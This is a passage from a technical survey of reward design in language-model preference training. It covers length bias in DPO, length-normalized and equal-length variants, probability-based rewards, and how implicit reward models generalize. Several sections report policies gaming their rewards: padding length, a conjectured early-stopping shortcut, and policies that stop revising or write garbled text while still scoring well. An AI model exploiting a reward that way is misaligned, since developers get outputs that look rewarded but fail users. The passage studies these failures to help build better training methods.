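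Park and colleagues also compared the implicit reward with length directly. The two were almost unrelated on the stored responses, but length explained 30% to 46% of the variance in reward on answers written by the trained policy. They conclude that the policy exploits its implicit reward on text unlike the training data.

But part of that correlation follows from the definition. When the policy samples the next token, the expected log-ratio at that position is a KL divergence, which is never negative. The sum of these log-ratios therefore tends to grow as the response gets longer, even if training taught the policy nothing about length. This may be why a penalty shortens the answers without removing the correlation. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) reports that length still explains 19% to 37% of the variance in 11 of Park and colleagues' 12 settings with a penalty. The doubling in length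 is better evidence of exploitation than the correlation is.

In later experiments, the growth depended on the starting model. Lu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Eliminating Biased Length Reliance of Direct Preference Optimization via Down-Sampled KL Divergence*, trained two larger models on UltraFeedback, a set of about 61,000 preference pairs. The average answer from Tulu 2 13B, which had received only supervised fine-tuning, grew from 262 tokens to 372. The average from Llama 3 8B Instruct went from 421 to 422. They attribute Llama's stable length to the preference training its developers had already given it.

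Lu and colleagues also tested whether the loss itself depends on length, apart from label bias. They built two subsets of 27,000 UltraFeedback pairs, one where the preferred response was always longer and one where it was always shorter. Tulu 2 averaged 51.0% on five benchmarks after DPO on the "longer" subset and 40.6% after DPO on the "shorter" one, where it scored only 6.0% on IFEval, a test of following precise instructions. When training on the "shorter" subset used equal numbers of tokens from both responses, the average was 49.7% and the IFEval score was 33.9%. The low scores don't by themselves prove a fault in the loss, because the "shorter" subset also teaches the model to favor brevity. But both runs on that subset used the same labels, and matching the token counts closed most of the gap in average score.

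They argue that a longer preferred response receives an overestimated reward, and that such pairs then contribute more to the gradient. But the weight $\sigma(-\Delta)$ falls as the reward gap $\Delta$ grows, so the extra influence must come from the longer response's additional token terms, all of which push the policy toward similar text.

### Averaging over tokens

Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, proposed a reward that drops the reference model and divides by length:

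$$r_{\text{SimPO}}(x,y) = \frac{\beta}{|y|} \log \pi(y \mid x)$$

The loss also subtracts a target margin $\gamma$ from the reward gap, so the preferred response has to lead by more than a hair.

One reason for the change was that text generation uses the policy alone, with no reference model. After DPO training, the preferred response had the higher average log-probability in only about half of the training pairs. Meng and colleagues rejected the plain sum of log-probabilities because it is usually lower for long responses. When the preferred response is the longer one, the policy has to inflate the probability of long text to rank it first. Training on the sum can therefore make a policy write longer responses, even though the sum favours short ones. When they removed the division by length from SimPO, the policy wrote longer and worse text.

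One of SimPO's three main benchmarks was AlpacaEval 2, where GPT-4 Turbo judges a model's answers to 805 instructions against its own. The benchmark's length-controlled win rate corrects for the judge's preference for long answers. SimPO beat DPO on this measure by 3.8 to 6.4 points in four settings. The gain cannot be attributed to length normalization alone, because SimPO also drops the reference model and adds a margin.

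Length-normalized DPO keeps the reference model and divides each implicit reward by the length of its response:

$$r_{\text{LN}}(x,y) = \frac{\beta}{|y|} \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

*Intelligently Weighting Multiple Reference Models for Direct Preference Optimization of LLMs* (2025) credits the method to Ahrabian and colleagues. *Limite 1B* (2026), a technical report on a language model, describes training with the method at $\beta = 5$, much higher than the 0.05 to 0.5 in Park and colleagues' experiments because averaging makes the reward much smaller. For a 50-token response, a $\beta$ of 5 gives each token the same weight as ordinary DPO with a $\beta$ of 0.1. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) also combines division by length with a reference model, and adds a margin that depends on how strong the preference was.

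Malladi (2024), in *The Hidden Infinity in Preference Learning*, worked out what has to be true for the division to make sense. Many preference labels come from another model, and such models tend to give longer responses higher scores. Malladi assumes that the labelling model's score is the length multiplied by the quality the developer cares about:

$$r_{\text{LM}}(x,y) = |y|\, r^{\star}(x,y)$$

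Dividing by length then recovers $r^{\star}$, and setting $r^{\star}$ equal to the policy's average log-probability gives a loss like SimPO's. However, an average log-probability is never positive, so multiplying it by length would give longer responses lower scores. Adding the same positive constant to every $r^{\star}$ fixes this, and the constant cancels when two values of $r^{\star}$ are compared.

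Park and colleagues instead base their penalty on the assumption that each extra token adds a fixed amount to the labeller's score, however good the response is. Under Malladi's equation, extra length raises the score of a good response more than that of a mediocre one. Malladi cites Singhal and colleagues' finding that reward grows linearly with length for some models, but a linear trend fits either assumption.

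Malladi acknowledges working backwards from length normalization to a justification, and sees no reason to think that $r^{\star}$ follows the Bradley-Terry model. The argument also applies only to labels from models. Malladi urges more caution with human labels, because length may come with useful information.

An average discards the total amount that a response contributes. *Token-weighted Direct Preference Optimization with Attention* (2026) describes a version of DPO that gives tokens different weights. Adding length normalization to it significantly lowered scores on MT-Bench and Arena-Hard, two tests of open-ended answers. The paper attributes the drop to the policy maximising the average reward per token at the expense of the total.

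### Can a policy satisfy the average by stopping early?

Length normalization may also create a new shortcut. In *REFA*, Gupta, Madhavan and colleagues (2024) start from the observation that later tokens tend to be more predictable. They conjecture that adding tokens to some coherent responses lowers the average uncertainty per token, and call this the Uncertainty Reduction with Sequence Length Assertion (URSLA). As evidence, they plot average uncertainty against length for responses in UltraFeedback, and show that it falls as length increases for both Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B.

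Suppose the first 20 tokens of a response have an average log-probability of −1.0 and the next 80 average −0.4. The whole response averages −0.52, so cutting it to its first 20 tokens would lower the average to −1.0. A loss that falls as a rejected response's average log-probability falls would therefore reward shortening the response, even if the policy learned nothing about why it was bad. Gupta and colleagues call this the URSLA shortcut.

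Stored responses can't get shorter during training, so the shortcut would have to work indirectly. At any point in a rejected response, the policy can make the rest less probable by moving probability from the next word to the end-of-sequence token. If this shift also occurs when the policy generates text, its responses will end too early. The plot supports the conjecture about uncertainty but not this further step. Training on preferred responses also has the opposite effect, because making them more probable means making the policy less likely to stop partway through them.

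Other researchers report mixed effects on length. When Lu and colleagues trained Pythia 2.8B on HH, the DPO model's answers averaged 250 tokens and the SimPO model's only 15. Where the dataset's preferred response was "I'll give you the links.", the SimPO model wrote "Sure!". GPT-4 still preferred the SimPO model's answers to those of the model before preference training 79% of the time, which raises doubts about GPT-4 as a judge. On TL;DR, where the SimPO model also wrote the shortest text, its win rate was only 33%. Yet a Mistral 7B model trained with SimPO on UltraFeedback wrote answers almost twice as long as before. Training with an averaged reward can evidently make a model end its answers early, but it doesn't always do so.

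REFA's fix acts on the end-of-sequence token (EOS):

$$\lambda \sum_{y} P(\text{EOS at } |y|) \cdot \max(0,\, L - |y|)$$

Here $L$ is the length of the longest response to the prompt and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty is larger when the policy gives a high probability to stopping where a shorter response stops, and it grows as that response gets shorter relative to $L$. It applies to good and bad responses alike, so it encourages longer text in general.

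The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2. In the instruct settings, the developers generated new responses with the model itself instead of using the stored ones.

| Starting model | DPO | DPO with Park and colleagues' penalty | SimPO | REFA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, base | 15.1 | 17.4 | 21.5 | 22.8 |
| Llama 3 8B, base | 18.2 | 17.6 | 22.0 | 25.6 |
| Mistral 7B, instruct | 26.8 | 27.3 | 32.1 | 32.5 |
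| Llama 3 8B, instruct | 40.3 | 41.1 | 44.7 | 49.7 |

REFA leads throughout, and three rounds of generating and training raised the Llama instruct model to 52.2%. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the penalty, because REFA also learns from several responses per prompt instead of one pair. Gupta and colleagues also took the SimPO figures from earlier work, which had used a different reward model to label the responses in the instruct settings.

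A better test is the experiment that varied $\lambda$ on the Mistral base model. Higher values made answers longer, and a moderate value of 0.00005 gave the best balance of results. This confirms that the stopping token effectively controls length, but it doesn't establish that SimPO's weakness was the shortcut, since longer answers could have helped for other reasons. A related penalty steers answers toward a fixed budget, such as 256 tokens.

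### Comparing equal numbers of tokens

A training program can compare the same number of tokens from each response instead of dividing by length. Lu and colleagues' method, SamPO, randomly picks as many tokens from the longer response as the shorter one has and adds up their log-ratios, each computed with the full preceding text. In the running example, it would keep 80 of the longer response's 300 tokens, and their log-ratios would total 1.6 on average, compared with 4 for the short response.

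This expected total is the average log-ratio multiplied by 80. SamPO therefore ranks a pair the same way as length-normalized DPO in expectation, but it gives more weight to pairs whose shorter response is long. Sampling also adds noise. Each token of the long response has only a 27% chance of being in the sample, so the comparison may miss the one sentence that made the response better.

Compared with DPO, SamPO raised the length-controlled win rate from 15.0% to 17.6% for Tulu 2 and from 23.2% to 32.0% for Llama 3, and shortened answers by about a tenth. On HH, it cut the average length from 250 tokens to 113 and won more comparisons. On TL;DR, it also won more comparisons, but its summaries were longer, at 70 tokens against DPO's 54. Using equal token counts removes one cause of length growth but doesn't control how long the policy's responses are.

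Lu and colleagues also tried averaging the log-ratios and multiplying by the mean length of the two responses. With Tulu 2, this scored 14.5%, worse than sampling. They argue that averaging erases the variation between tokens. But the two methods also differ in scale. The multiplier in the example would be 190 instead of 80, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of averaging.

Xiao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Bridging the Reward-Generation Gap in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, keep the beginning instead of a random sample. Their method, Prefix-Oriented Equal-length Training (POET), cuts the longer response to the length of the shorter one and then runs DPO or SimPO as usual. Whether this differs from sampling depends on where the gains are. Suppose the long response still gains 6 in total, but 4.8 of it comes from the first 80 tokens:

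| What the program compares | Long response, even gains | Long response, mostly early gains | Short response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum over all tokens | 6 | 6 | 4 |
| Average per token | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| 80 random tokens, expected total | 1.6 | 1.6 | 4 |
| First 80 tokens | 1.6 | 4.8 | 4 |

With early gains, the long response wins under truncation and loses under averaging, because its later tokens dilute a strong start.

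Truncation assumes that the preference label still holds for the shortened pair. Xiao and colleagues prove that comparing beginnings of equal length leads to the same optimal policy as comparing whole responses, but only if the comparison includes the expected value of whatever comes next. POET leaves that value out because it has no way to compute it. Xiao and colleagues justify the omission with an experiment in which they cut both responses in 1,000 UltraFeedback pairs at various points, had a model complete them and scored the results with a reward model. The difference in quality appeared early and then grew more and more slowly.

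They also checked whether the better response stayed better after truncation. It did in 91.4% of pairs in the original UltraFeedback data, and in 93.8% and 98.5% of pairs in two datasets that Llama 3 8B Instruct had generated.

In experiments by Xiao and colleagues, POET raised the length-controlled win rate of DPO in all four settings, from 12.9% to 24.7% for the Mistral base model but only from 78.4% to 79.7% for Gemma 2 9B. With Llama 3 8B Instruct, answers became about a fifth shorter and the length-controlled rate rose from 65.9% to 70.4%, but the uncorrected rate fell from 63.3% to 58.2% and the win rate on Arena-Hard from 36.3% to 29.1%. The researchers attribute these drops to the judges' preference for verbose answers, but the shorter answers may also have left out something useful.

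They compared POET with SamPO and with D²PO, which keeps whole responses but gives each token 2% less weight than the one before. These are length-controlled win rates for the Mistral base model:

| Change to the method | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12.9 | 20.0 |
| Random tokens (SamPO) | 22.4 | 19.6 |
| Declining weights (D²PO) | 15.1 | 12.5 |
| Equal-length truncation (POET) | 24.7 | 24.2 |

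With DPO, random sampling produced most of the improvement that truncation did, which suggests that equal token counts mattered more than the focus on early text. As expected, random sampling changed little with SimPO, which already divides by length. Truncation still added 4.2 points there, which looks like a separate benefit of training on the beginnings of responses. But focusing on early tokens is not enough by itself, or D²PO would have done better.

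### Where DPO's signal sits

Other evidence also locates much of the training signal near the start. Qi, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Shallow Preference Signals*, measured the KL divergence between a DPO-trained Llama 3 model and its reference model at each position in a response. It was highest for the first tokens and then dropped sharply. They also trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with DPO on responses cut to a percentage of their original length:

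| Part of each response kept | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|
| No DPO training | 21.5 |
| All | 24.9 |
| First 50% | 25.2 |
| First 40% | 24.9 |
| First 33% | 23.5 |
| First 25% | 21.1 |

The second half of the responses added nothing measurable. But cutting every response by the same percentage does not correct for length, because it shortens responses of 300 and 80 tokens to, for example, 150 and 40, and leaves the ratio between them unchanged. Xiao and colleagues also tried such cuts. Keeping half of each response raised their DPO model from 12.9% to 17.2%, a much smaller gain than they got from matching the lengths.

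A strong early signal also doesn't prove that late tokens are unimportant. The KL divergence measures where DPO changed the model, not where people see quality. Qi and colleagues themselves warn that training on the beginnings of responses may improve benchmark scores while moving a model away from what people want.

Truncation suits safety training well because a refusal usually shows in the first few words. When Xiao and colleagues trained the Mistral base model on pairs labelled for safety, POET raised the share of safe responses to harmful requests from 45.2% to 82.1%. Truncation suits mathematics poorly because it can remove the final answer, which may decide which solution is better. Xiao and colleagues accept this limit but add that developers rarely use DPO for such tasks.

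Label consistency after truncation only partly predicts whether POET will help. With SimPO, POET lowered the win rate by 2.8 points on the dataset with 93.8% consistency and raised it by 2.0 points on the one with 98.5%. Yet it helped the Mistral base model, where consistency was only 91.4%. That figure may be too low, because the completions came from a different model than the original responses.

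### When to use a sum, an average or a matched length

These comparisons can rank two responses differently only if the responses have different numbers of tokens. Whether the rankings then differ depends on how much the extra tokens change each score.

DPO's derivation supports only the sum, which suits labels that describe the value of the whole response. If one answer covers five necessary steps and another covers two, the extra length is part of why the first is better. When labellers also like length for its own sake, a penalty such as Park and colleagues' can account for this preference while keeping the sum.

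Averaging over tokens makes more sense when both responses do the same job and one uses more words. It suits preference labels that favour padding, but it undervalues completeness, so developers should check that the policy isn't stopping early. SamPO relies on much the same judgment about quality. Truncating the responses to the same length works when the opening determines which response is better, as with a refusal or a choice of format, but not when the decisive part comes late.

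We can't tell from preference labels alone whether longer answers really are better or every annotator has the same bias toward length, because both would produce identical votes. *BA-DPO* (Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi, 2026) proves this for a version of DPO that estimates how much each annotator favours some feature, such as length. We can still tell from the labels whether one annotator likes length more than another does.

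By default, their method treats the shared preference as bias and keeps the feature about as common as it was under the reference model. On MultiPref, a dataset with 227 identified annotators, this removed about half of the lengthening that DPO caused, with no loss in judged quality. Ferrara and colleagues call the choice of default a normative decision, which developers have to make.

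## Fluency and predictable wording in probability rewards

Readers call a text fluent when it is grammatical, clear and easy to follow. The nearest thing a language model can measure is predictability, meaning how much probability it gives to each next token. The two often go together, since garbled text is usually hard to predict. But a reply that repeats one sentence five times gets more predictable with each repetition and worse to read, while a well-chosen comparison may depend on a word that the model gave a probability of 0.001. Probability rewards respond only to predictability. (Human raters and judging models have their own liking for familiar wording, which enters rewards by a different route.)

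### Baseline predictability and conditional change

Suppose developers want to reward some added text $c$, such as a description of a user or a reasoning trace, for making a response $y$ more probable. The log-probability of the response after that text splits exactly into two parts:

$$\log \pi(y \mid x, c) = \underbrace{\log \pi(y \mid x)}_{\text{baseline predictability}} + \underbrace{\log \pi(y \mid x, c) - \log \pi(y \mid x)}_{\text{conditional change}}$$

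Take two 40-token replies to a question about storing tomatoes, and a description saying that the user wants a reason with every recommendation. With invented figures:

| Reply | Log-probability without the description | With the description | Conditional change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional wording, no reasons | −30 | −29 | +1 |
| Unusual wording, with reasons | −75 | −69 | +6 |

The description helps the reply with reasons much more than it helps the conventional reply. The conventional reply still leads by 40, because it started 45 ahead and the description narrowed the gap by only 5.

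Subtracting the baseline predictability leaves +1 and +6. This is the right comparison if the reward should measure only how well a reply fits this user, but not if it should also measure general quality, because typos lower a reply's baseline predictability and subtracting the baseline removes that penalty.

The subtraction often has no effect. When a group contains several descriptions for one stored reply, the baseline predictability is the same in every reward, so subtracting the group's average removes it anyway. The subtraction matters when the reward compares different replies or uses a threshold. Suppose a description gets a reward of 1 if it makes the preferred reply more probable than the rejected one, and 0 otherwise. If the user preferred the unusual reply, hardly any description could close a gap of 45, so every description in the group would get 0 and the policy would learn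 nothing. If the program compares conditional changes instead, this description gets 1.

A harder problem is that the added text can make a response more probable for reasons unrelated to what the user likes. A description in a breezy tone makes breezy replies more probable, and one that mentions "shelf life" makes replies with that phrase more probable. Of the +6 in the example, 2 might come from the stated preference and 4 from shared vocabulary. The subtraction keeps both parts because both result from adding the description.

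Piao and Park use a similar difference to assign credit among the tokens of a reasoning trace. They take each token's log-probability under the current policy with the correct answer in the prompt, and subtract its log-probability under the frozen initial model without the answer. Tokens that the answer makes more likely get a larger share of the trace's advantage. A token that only repeats a word of the answer would also score well. Once training has begun, the two terms come from different models, so the difference also includes whatever the policy has learned since.

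Adding this step to Piao and Park's log-probability reward raised average accuracy from 31.5% to 34.0% in mathematics and science, and from 36.4% to 37.0% on general benchmarks. More than half of the mathematics and science gain comes from AMC23, a competition test on which accuracy rose from 20% to 30%. AMC23 scores move in steps of 2.5 points, which implies that the test has 40 problems and the rise amounts to four more correct answers. Piao and Park also found that token-level credit could destabilise training unless they limited its size and kept it from reversing the sign of a trace's advantage.

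### One correct answer in three wordings

A stored reference answer is one wording among many. The more evenly the policy spreads its probability over correct wordings, the less is left for the stored one. Suppose the reference is "Paris is the capital." and the policy has these probabilities after two different traces:

| Answer | After trace A | After trace B |
|---|---|---|
| "The capital is Paris." | 0.45 | 0.05 |
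| "It's Paris." | 0.30 | 0.05 |
| "Paris is the capital." (stored) | 0.15 | 0.50 |
| "Lyon is the capital." | 0.10 | 0.40 |

The policy answers correctly 90% of the time after trace A and only 60% of the time after trace B. But the log-probability of the stored answer is −1.90 after trace A and −0.69 after trace B, so trace B receives the higher reward. A trace like B might discuss several cities in sentences of the form "X is the capital", which makes the stored answer's word order more probable but the correct city less probable. Subtracting the stored answer's log-probability without a trace changes both rewards by the same amount, so trace B still scores higher.

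Long answers make this problem worse because the wording of every sentence can vary. Averaging token probabilities reduces the effect of a single unexpected word. Yu and colleagues describe a three-token answer whose first token has a probability of 0.01 after one trace and 0.05 after another, perhaps only because of a synonym, while the others stay at 0.7 and 0.9. The average rises only from 0.537 to 0.550. Averaging also reduces the effect of an unexpected token when that token determines whether the answer is correct.

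Yu and colleagues' human evaluation suggests that the average token probability still tracks correctness fairly well. Annotators marked eight responses to each of 50 mathematical and 50 general questions, and Yu and colleagues checked how often each reward ranked a correct response above an incorrect one. Guessing would succeed 50% of the time. On the general questions, a rule-based checker succeeded 61% of the time and a trained verifier model 69%. The average token probability beat both, even when it came from a model with only half a billion parameters. They also found almost no correlation between the reward and the entropy of the sampled responses, a measure of how uncertain the policy was while writing them. This is only weak evidence about the fluency confound, which concerns the predictability of the stored answer.

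### Subtracting a score without reasoning

RLPR, the method of Yu and colleagues, computes the average token probability of the reference answer twice, once after the trace and once directly after the question. The reward is the difference, clipped to lie between 0 and 1:

$$\hat{r} = \text{clip}(r - r',\, 0,\, 1)$$

The subtraction is meant to remove the influence of the question and the reference answer. Without it, accuracy fell from 55.4% to 52.7% on TheoremQA and from 56.5% to 54.1% on Minerva.

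If the training program subtracts a group average, however, the no-reasoning score $r'$ cancels, so any real effect must come from the clipping. Suppose four traces score 0.30, 0.40, 0.55 and 0.70, and the score without reasoning is 0.50. The differences are −0.20, −0.10, 0.05 and 0.20, and the trace that scored 0.55 has an advantage of +0.06. Clipping the negative differences to zero gives rewards of 0, 0, 0.05 and 0.20. The same trace then has an advantage of −0.01, so the policy moves away from it even though it scored higher than $r'$.

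Clipping also gives every trace for a prompt a reward of 0 when none of them beats the direct answer. RLPR would then drop the prompt, because it filters out prompts whose rewards vary little. Dropping it may help, since the policy learns little from ranking four unhelpful traces. The ablation doesn't separate any such benefit from that of removing baseline predictability.

### Ranking traces within a group

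*NOVER* (2025), which trains on ordinary question-and-answer data without a verifier, drops the subtraction, arguing that GRPO already does much the same. This holds whether the reward is a plain difference from the no-reasoning score or a relative improvement over it, since dividing by a constant also cancels out. Improvements in perplexity still varied so much in scale between examples that training became unstable.

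The method therefore keeps only the order of the traces. With $n$ valid traces for a prompt, the one with the lowest perplexity gets a reward of 1, the next gets $(n-1)/n$, and so on down to $1/n$. Four traces with perplexities of 1.20, 1.21, 1.50 and 3.00 would get rewards of 1, 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25. For questions with one objectively correct answer, only the best trace gets a reward. Ranking prevents a single improbable word in the reference from producing an enormous reward, but it treats the tiny gap between the first two traces the same as the large gap between the last two. It also preserves any preference for traces that match the wording of the reference.

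*NOVER*'s perplexity has a further adjustment, which brings trace length back into the reward:

$$P = \exp\left(-\frac{\log \pi(a^{\star} \mid p, z)}{n_a \,(1 + \log |z|)}\right)$$

Here $n_a$ is the number of tokens in the answer and $|z|$ the number in the trace. The extra divisor is meant to reduce a length bias, but it grows with trace length, so it doesn't cancel within the group. Suppose the answer's average log-probability is −1.0 after a 100-token trace and −1.2 after a 400-token one. With natural logarithms, the perplexities are 1.195 and 1.187, so the longer trace ranks first even though it makes the answer less probable. A second reward works against this by counting how many other traces in the group have both higher perplexity and greater length.

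*NOVER* raised the average accuracy of a Qwen 2.5 7B model over seven tasks from 31.1% to 47.3%, compared with 38.9% for supervised fine-tuning. The ablations track completion length instead of accuracy, so they don't show how much the ranking contributed to this gain. They do suggest that text can make an answer more predictable without being readable. In the simplest version, which used only the ranking and a reward for correct format, some runs produced overlong, garbled text, and others stopped reasoning and wrote little more than a keyword, such as the academic discipline of the question.

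In these experiments, the scoring model is a slowly updated copy of the policy. Keeping it close to the policy prevented most of the failures. Adding the reward for short, effective traces and giving badly formatted completions no other reward let runs partly recover. With all these measures, training stayed stable for more than 200,000 steps.

### Weighting the tokens that reasoning changes

The reasoning that comes before a long reference answer barely changes the probability of most words in it. Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Reasoning Optimization*, estimate that only 2% to 3% of the tokens in their datasets noticeably change in probability depending on the reasoning trace. Averaging over all tokens dilutes the signal from these few with noise from the rest.

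An example from ParaRev, a dataset in which the model revises a paragraph of a scientific paper after reading reviewers' comments, illustrates the problem. For one paragraph, 16 outputs were sampled and ranked by hand. In one reasoning trace, the model correctly noticed that an overview of the paper had moved and adapted the paragraph, but left out some section numbers. In another, it gave up. The plain log-probability reward was higher for the trace in which the model gave up, because the good trace had made the token "2" less probable. Only three tokens of the reference depended appreciably on the reasoning, and one of them was a full stop.

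Very improbable tokens cause the most noise on the log scale. When the reference uses a style or format that the policy wouldn't choose, a token's log-probability may vary between −4 and −25 from one trace to the next, although its probability stays close to zero. In simulations by Xu and colleagues, the average log-probability tracked the informative tokens least closely, and the average probability did somewhat better.

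Their reward gives more weight to tokens whose probability varies across the traces for a prompt:

$$r_i = \sum_{j} w_j \,\text{clip}(q_{ij},\, \lambda_{\text{low}},\, \lambda_{\text{high}}), \qquad w_j = \frac{e^{\omega \sigma_j}}{\sum_k e^{\omega \sigma_k}}$$

$q_{ij}$ is the probability of reference token $j$ after trace $i$, $\sigma_j$ is its standard deviation over the traces, and $\omega$, usually 1 to 2, controls how strongly variation counts. Clipping treats all probabilities below roughly 0.05 as equal, and all those above roughly 0.85 as equal. A token that stays below the lower threshold after every trace therefore adds the same amount to each reward and doesn't affect how the traces compare.

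| Dataset and measure | Untrained | Average log-probability | Average probability | Variance weighting | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ParaRev, win rate against the untrained model | 50.0 | 49.5 | 54.3 | 57.8 | 63.7 |
| RaR-Medicine, same measure | 50.0 | 48.0 | 52.3 | 54.2 | 57.6 |
| ContractNLI, macro-F1 | 68.1 | 73.6 | 78.2 | 80.6 | 84.5 |
| FinQA, accuracy | 58.1 | 66.4 | 66.8 | 67.1 | 68.4 |

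The gain over the average probability is 3.5 points on ParaRev and only 0.3 on FinQA, a set of financial questions with short answers, where most tokens carry information. That fits the explanation of dilution. Variance weighting also reached comparable scores in a half to a third of the training steps on the three datasets other than FinQA. (Xu and colleagues label the log-probability baseline VeriFree, although VeriFree rewards the plain probability.)

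The weights may have less effect than their name suggests. If $\sigma_j$ is the standard deviation of a probability, as the formula implies, it cannot exceed 0.5. With $\omega = 2$, the most variable token possible weighs only 2.7 times as much as a constant one. In a 200-token answer with four informative tokens whose $\sigma$ is 0.3, the weighting would raise those four tokens' share of the total weight from 2% to about 3.5%. The clipping could therefore account for a good part of the gain, but the comparison in the table can't separate the two effects because it changes the weighting and the clipping together.

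A token's probability can also vary across traces for reasons other than the quality of the reasoning. If only some traces quote a reviewer's phrase, the probabilities of that phrase's tokens will vary, and the reward will emphasise those tokens. On ParaRev, the policy sometimes stopped revising the paragraph but still earned high rewards. When every answer in a group is bad, the reward still ranks them, and GRPO turns the ranking into full-sized advantages.

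Xu and colleagues responded by checking the answers themselves. A frozen copy of the initial model writes a few yes-or-no criteria for each prompt, and the program rejects the whole group of answers if they miss too many criteria. The full method also filters the prompts, keeping mainly those whose most variable tokens vary a lot. Together these two steps added 5.9 points on ParaRev, more than the variance weighting had. When the researchers used the same criteria as a score in the reward instead of rejecting groups, the policy again stopped revising.

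The wording or quality of the reference still matters. When references written by Claude Sonnet 4.6 replaced the human ones, the full method's win rate on ParaRev fell from 63.7% to 57.4%. Xu and colleagues propose averaging the reward over several valid references, which would more directly address the spread of probability across different wordings, but they leave this for future work.

### The same data with two ways of computing the reward

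The methods above try to repair a reward that depends on exact tokens. In *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) measured how much that dependence harms the reward. They trained reward models in pairs, using the same initial language model, preference data and Bradley-Terry loss for both. One model in each pair used DPO's implicit reward, which is computed from the probability of the response. The other was an explicit reward model, which computes a score by multiplying the network's internal representation of the whole response by a learned set of weights.

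In their analysis, they hold the internal representations fixed and ask how training on one preference pair changes the reward of another response. For the explicit model, the change depends only on whether that response's representation is closer to the preferred response or the rejected one. Two paraphrases with similar representations rise together. For the implicit model, each token of the new response also interacts with each token of the training responses, through a coefficient

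$$\rho = \mathbb{1}[u = v] - \pi(u \mid \text{context of } v) - \pi(v \mid \text{context of } u) + \langle \pi, \pi' \rangle$$

where $v$ is the training token, $u$ the new one, and the last term measures how similar the model's predictions are in the two contexts. Suppose "agree" has a probability of 0.4 and "concur" 0.3 in both contexts, with the rest spread thinly over other words. Training on a preferred response with "agree" then gives "agree" a coefficient of about +0.45 and "concur" one of −0.45. An unrelated word gets only −0.15. The synonym loses most because it competes for the same place in the sentence.

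If all training responses are one token long, the preferred and rejected tokens follow the same prompt, so their effects on unseen tokens cancel. Razin and colleagues prove that the implicit reward model then ranks pairs of unseen tokens with an accuracy of exactly 0.5, however long it trains. The explicit reward model can rank them correctly if its representations separate good responses from bad ones. In longer responses the contexts differ, so the effects may not cancel, and the implicit model's accuracy can fall below chance.

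In a controlled test, the prompts asked whether the model agreed with a statement, and the researchers wrote four preferred responses that agreed and four rejected ones that disagreed. Explicit and implicit reward models both ranked these responses perfectly. On paraphrases with different words, the explicit models' accuracy stayed at 1.0, while the implicit models' accuracy fell to about 0.02, meaning they preferred the wrong answer almost every time.

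The gap was much smaller for ordinary chat. The researchers trained six language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on UltraFeedback or on RewardMATH, a set of mathematical solutions, and averaged the results:

| Training data | Test | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | Held-out pairs | 0.752 | 0.646 |
| UltraFeedback | Responses paraphrased or translated | 0.665 | 0.602 |
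| UltraFeedback | Mathematics and code | 0.621 | 0.720 |
| RewardMATH | Held-out pairs | 0.971 | 0.972 |
| RewardMATH | Another mathematics set | 0.988 | 0.515 |
| RewardMATH | Chat and code | 0.505 | 0.517 |

After training on UltraFeedback, the explicit models were more accurate than the implicit models on reworded responses, but rewording lowered their accuracy by 8.7 points, compared with 4.4 for the implicit models. The explicit models already had most of their lead on held-out pairs. Razin and colleagues see this as further support, since held-out responses also express familiar qualities in new words. The drop to 0.515 after training on RewardMATH is larger, but that test uses a different dataset, so wording may not be the only thing that changed. The implicit models also did ten points better than the explicit models when the subject moved from chat to mathematics and code, which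 the theory does not explain.

The researchers also tested whether the gap arises because an implicit reward model has to learn to write good responses as well as recognise them. They trained both types of model to recognise Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes that visit every point of a network once and return to the start. The implicit models identified 99.3% of unseen cases correctly but could not produce a single valid route. The gap also remained when the researchers stopped dividing by the reference model's probability, so this division evidently does not make the reward less sensitive to exact tokens.

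### When confidence itself is the reward

Some methods use no reference answer and reward the policy for the probability of its own response. Predictability is then the target of training. The expected reward is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[\log \pi(y \mid x)\big] = -H(\pi)$$

where $H$ is the entropy of the policy's responses. Raising this reward means concentrating probability on fewer responses, whatever they say.

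Trace B in the Paris example shows the risk. The policy's answers in this trace have an average log-probability of −1.01. The advantage is +0.32 for "Paris is the capital.", +0.10 for "Lyon is the capital.", and −1.98 for each of the two other correct wordings. The policy learns to give the wrong answer more often because it was already fairly common, and to avoid correct answers that are worded less commonly.

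Concentration can still help if the most common answer is usually right. Yu and colleagues note that minimising entropy improves reasoning in some model families but reduces diversity and possibly exploration. Yang and colleagues warn more generally that rewards backed by less independent evidence are more vulnerable to miscalibration, correlated errors and exploitation.

Ordinary right-or-wrong rewards also narrow the policy, and a confidence reward would narrow it further. The evidence that right-or-wrong rewards do this comes from *Back to Basics* (Li, Goncharova and colleagues, 2026), which shares its short title with the 2024 paper on baselines. They trained Qwen 2.5 7B with GRPO on mathematics and tested it on six benchmarks. The share of problems solved with one attempt rose from 23.6% to 37.6%, but the share solved at least once in 32 attempts fell from 57.1% to 54.7%.

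ProGRPO, a method from Li and colleagues, uses confidence as a penalty. When a group contains both right and wrong answers, it lowers the advantage of responses the policy was confident about and raises that of the others. This increased the score to 43.3% with one attempt and to 68.5% with 32. A 32-billion-parameter model improved from 47.9% to 52.7% with one attempt and from 63.1% to 72.2% with 32.

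One approach computes confidence only from the roughly 20% of tokens about which the policy was least certain, because elsewhere the most likely token often has a probability above 0.9. Suppose two 100-token responses each have 80 tokens with probability 0.95, and the remaining 20 have probability 0.3 in the first response and 0.5 in the second. Length normalization over all tokens gives geometric mean probabilities of 0.75 and 0.84. Over the uncertain tokens alone, the means are 0.3 and 0.5, which separates the responses much more clearly. This makes confidence easier to measure, but rewarding it would still favour predictable text, now at the positions where the policy had several plausible tokens.

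### Recovering the instruction from the response

A bland reply such as "Great question, there are many factors to consider" is probable after almost any prompt. Bayes' rule suggests a way to discount it:

$$\log p(x \mid y) = \log p(x) + \log p(y \mid x) - \log p(y)$$

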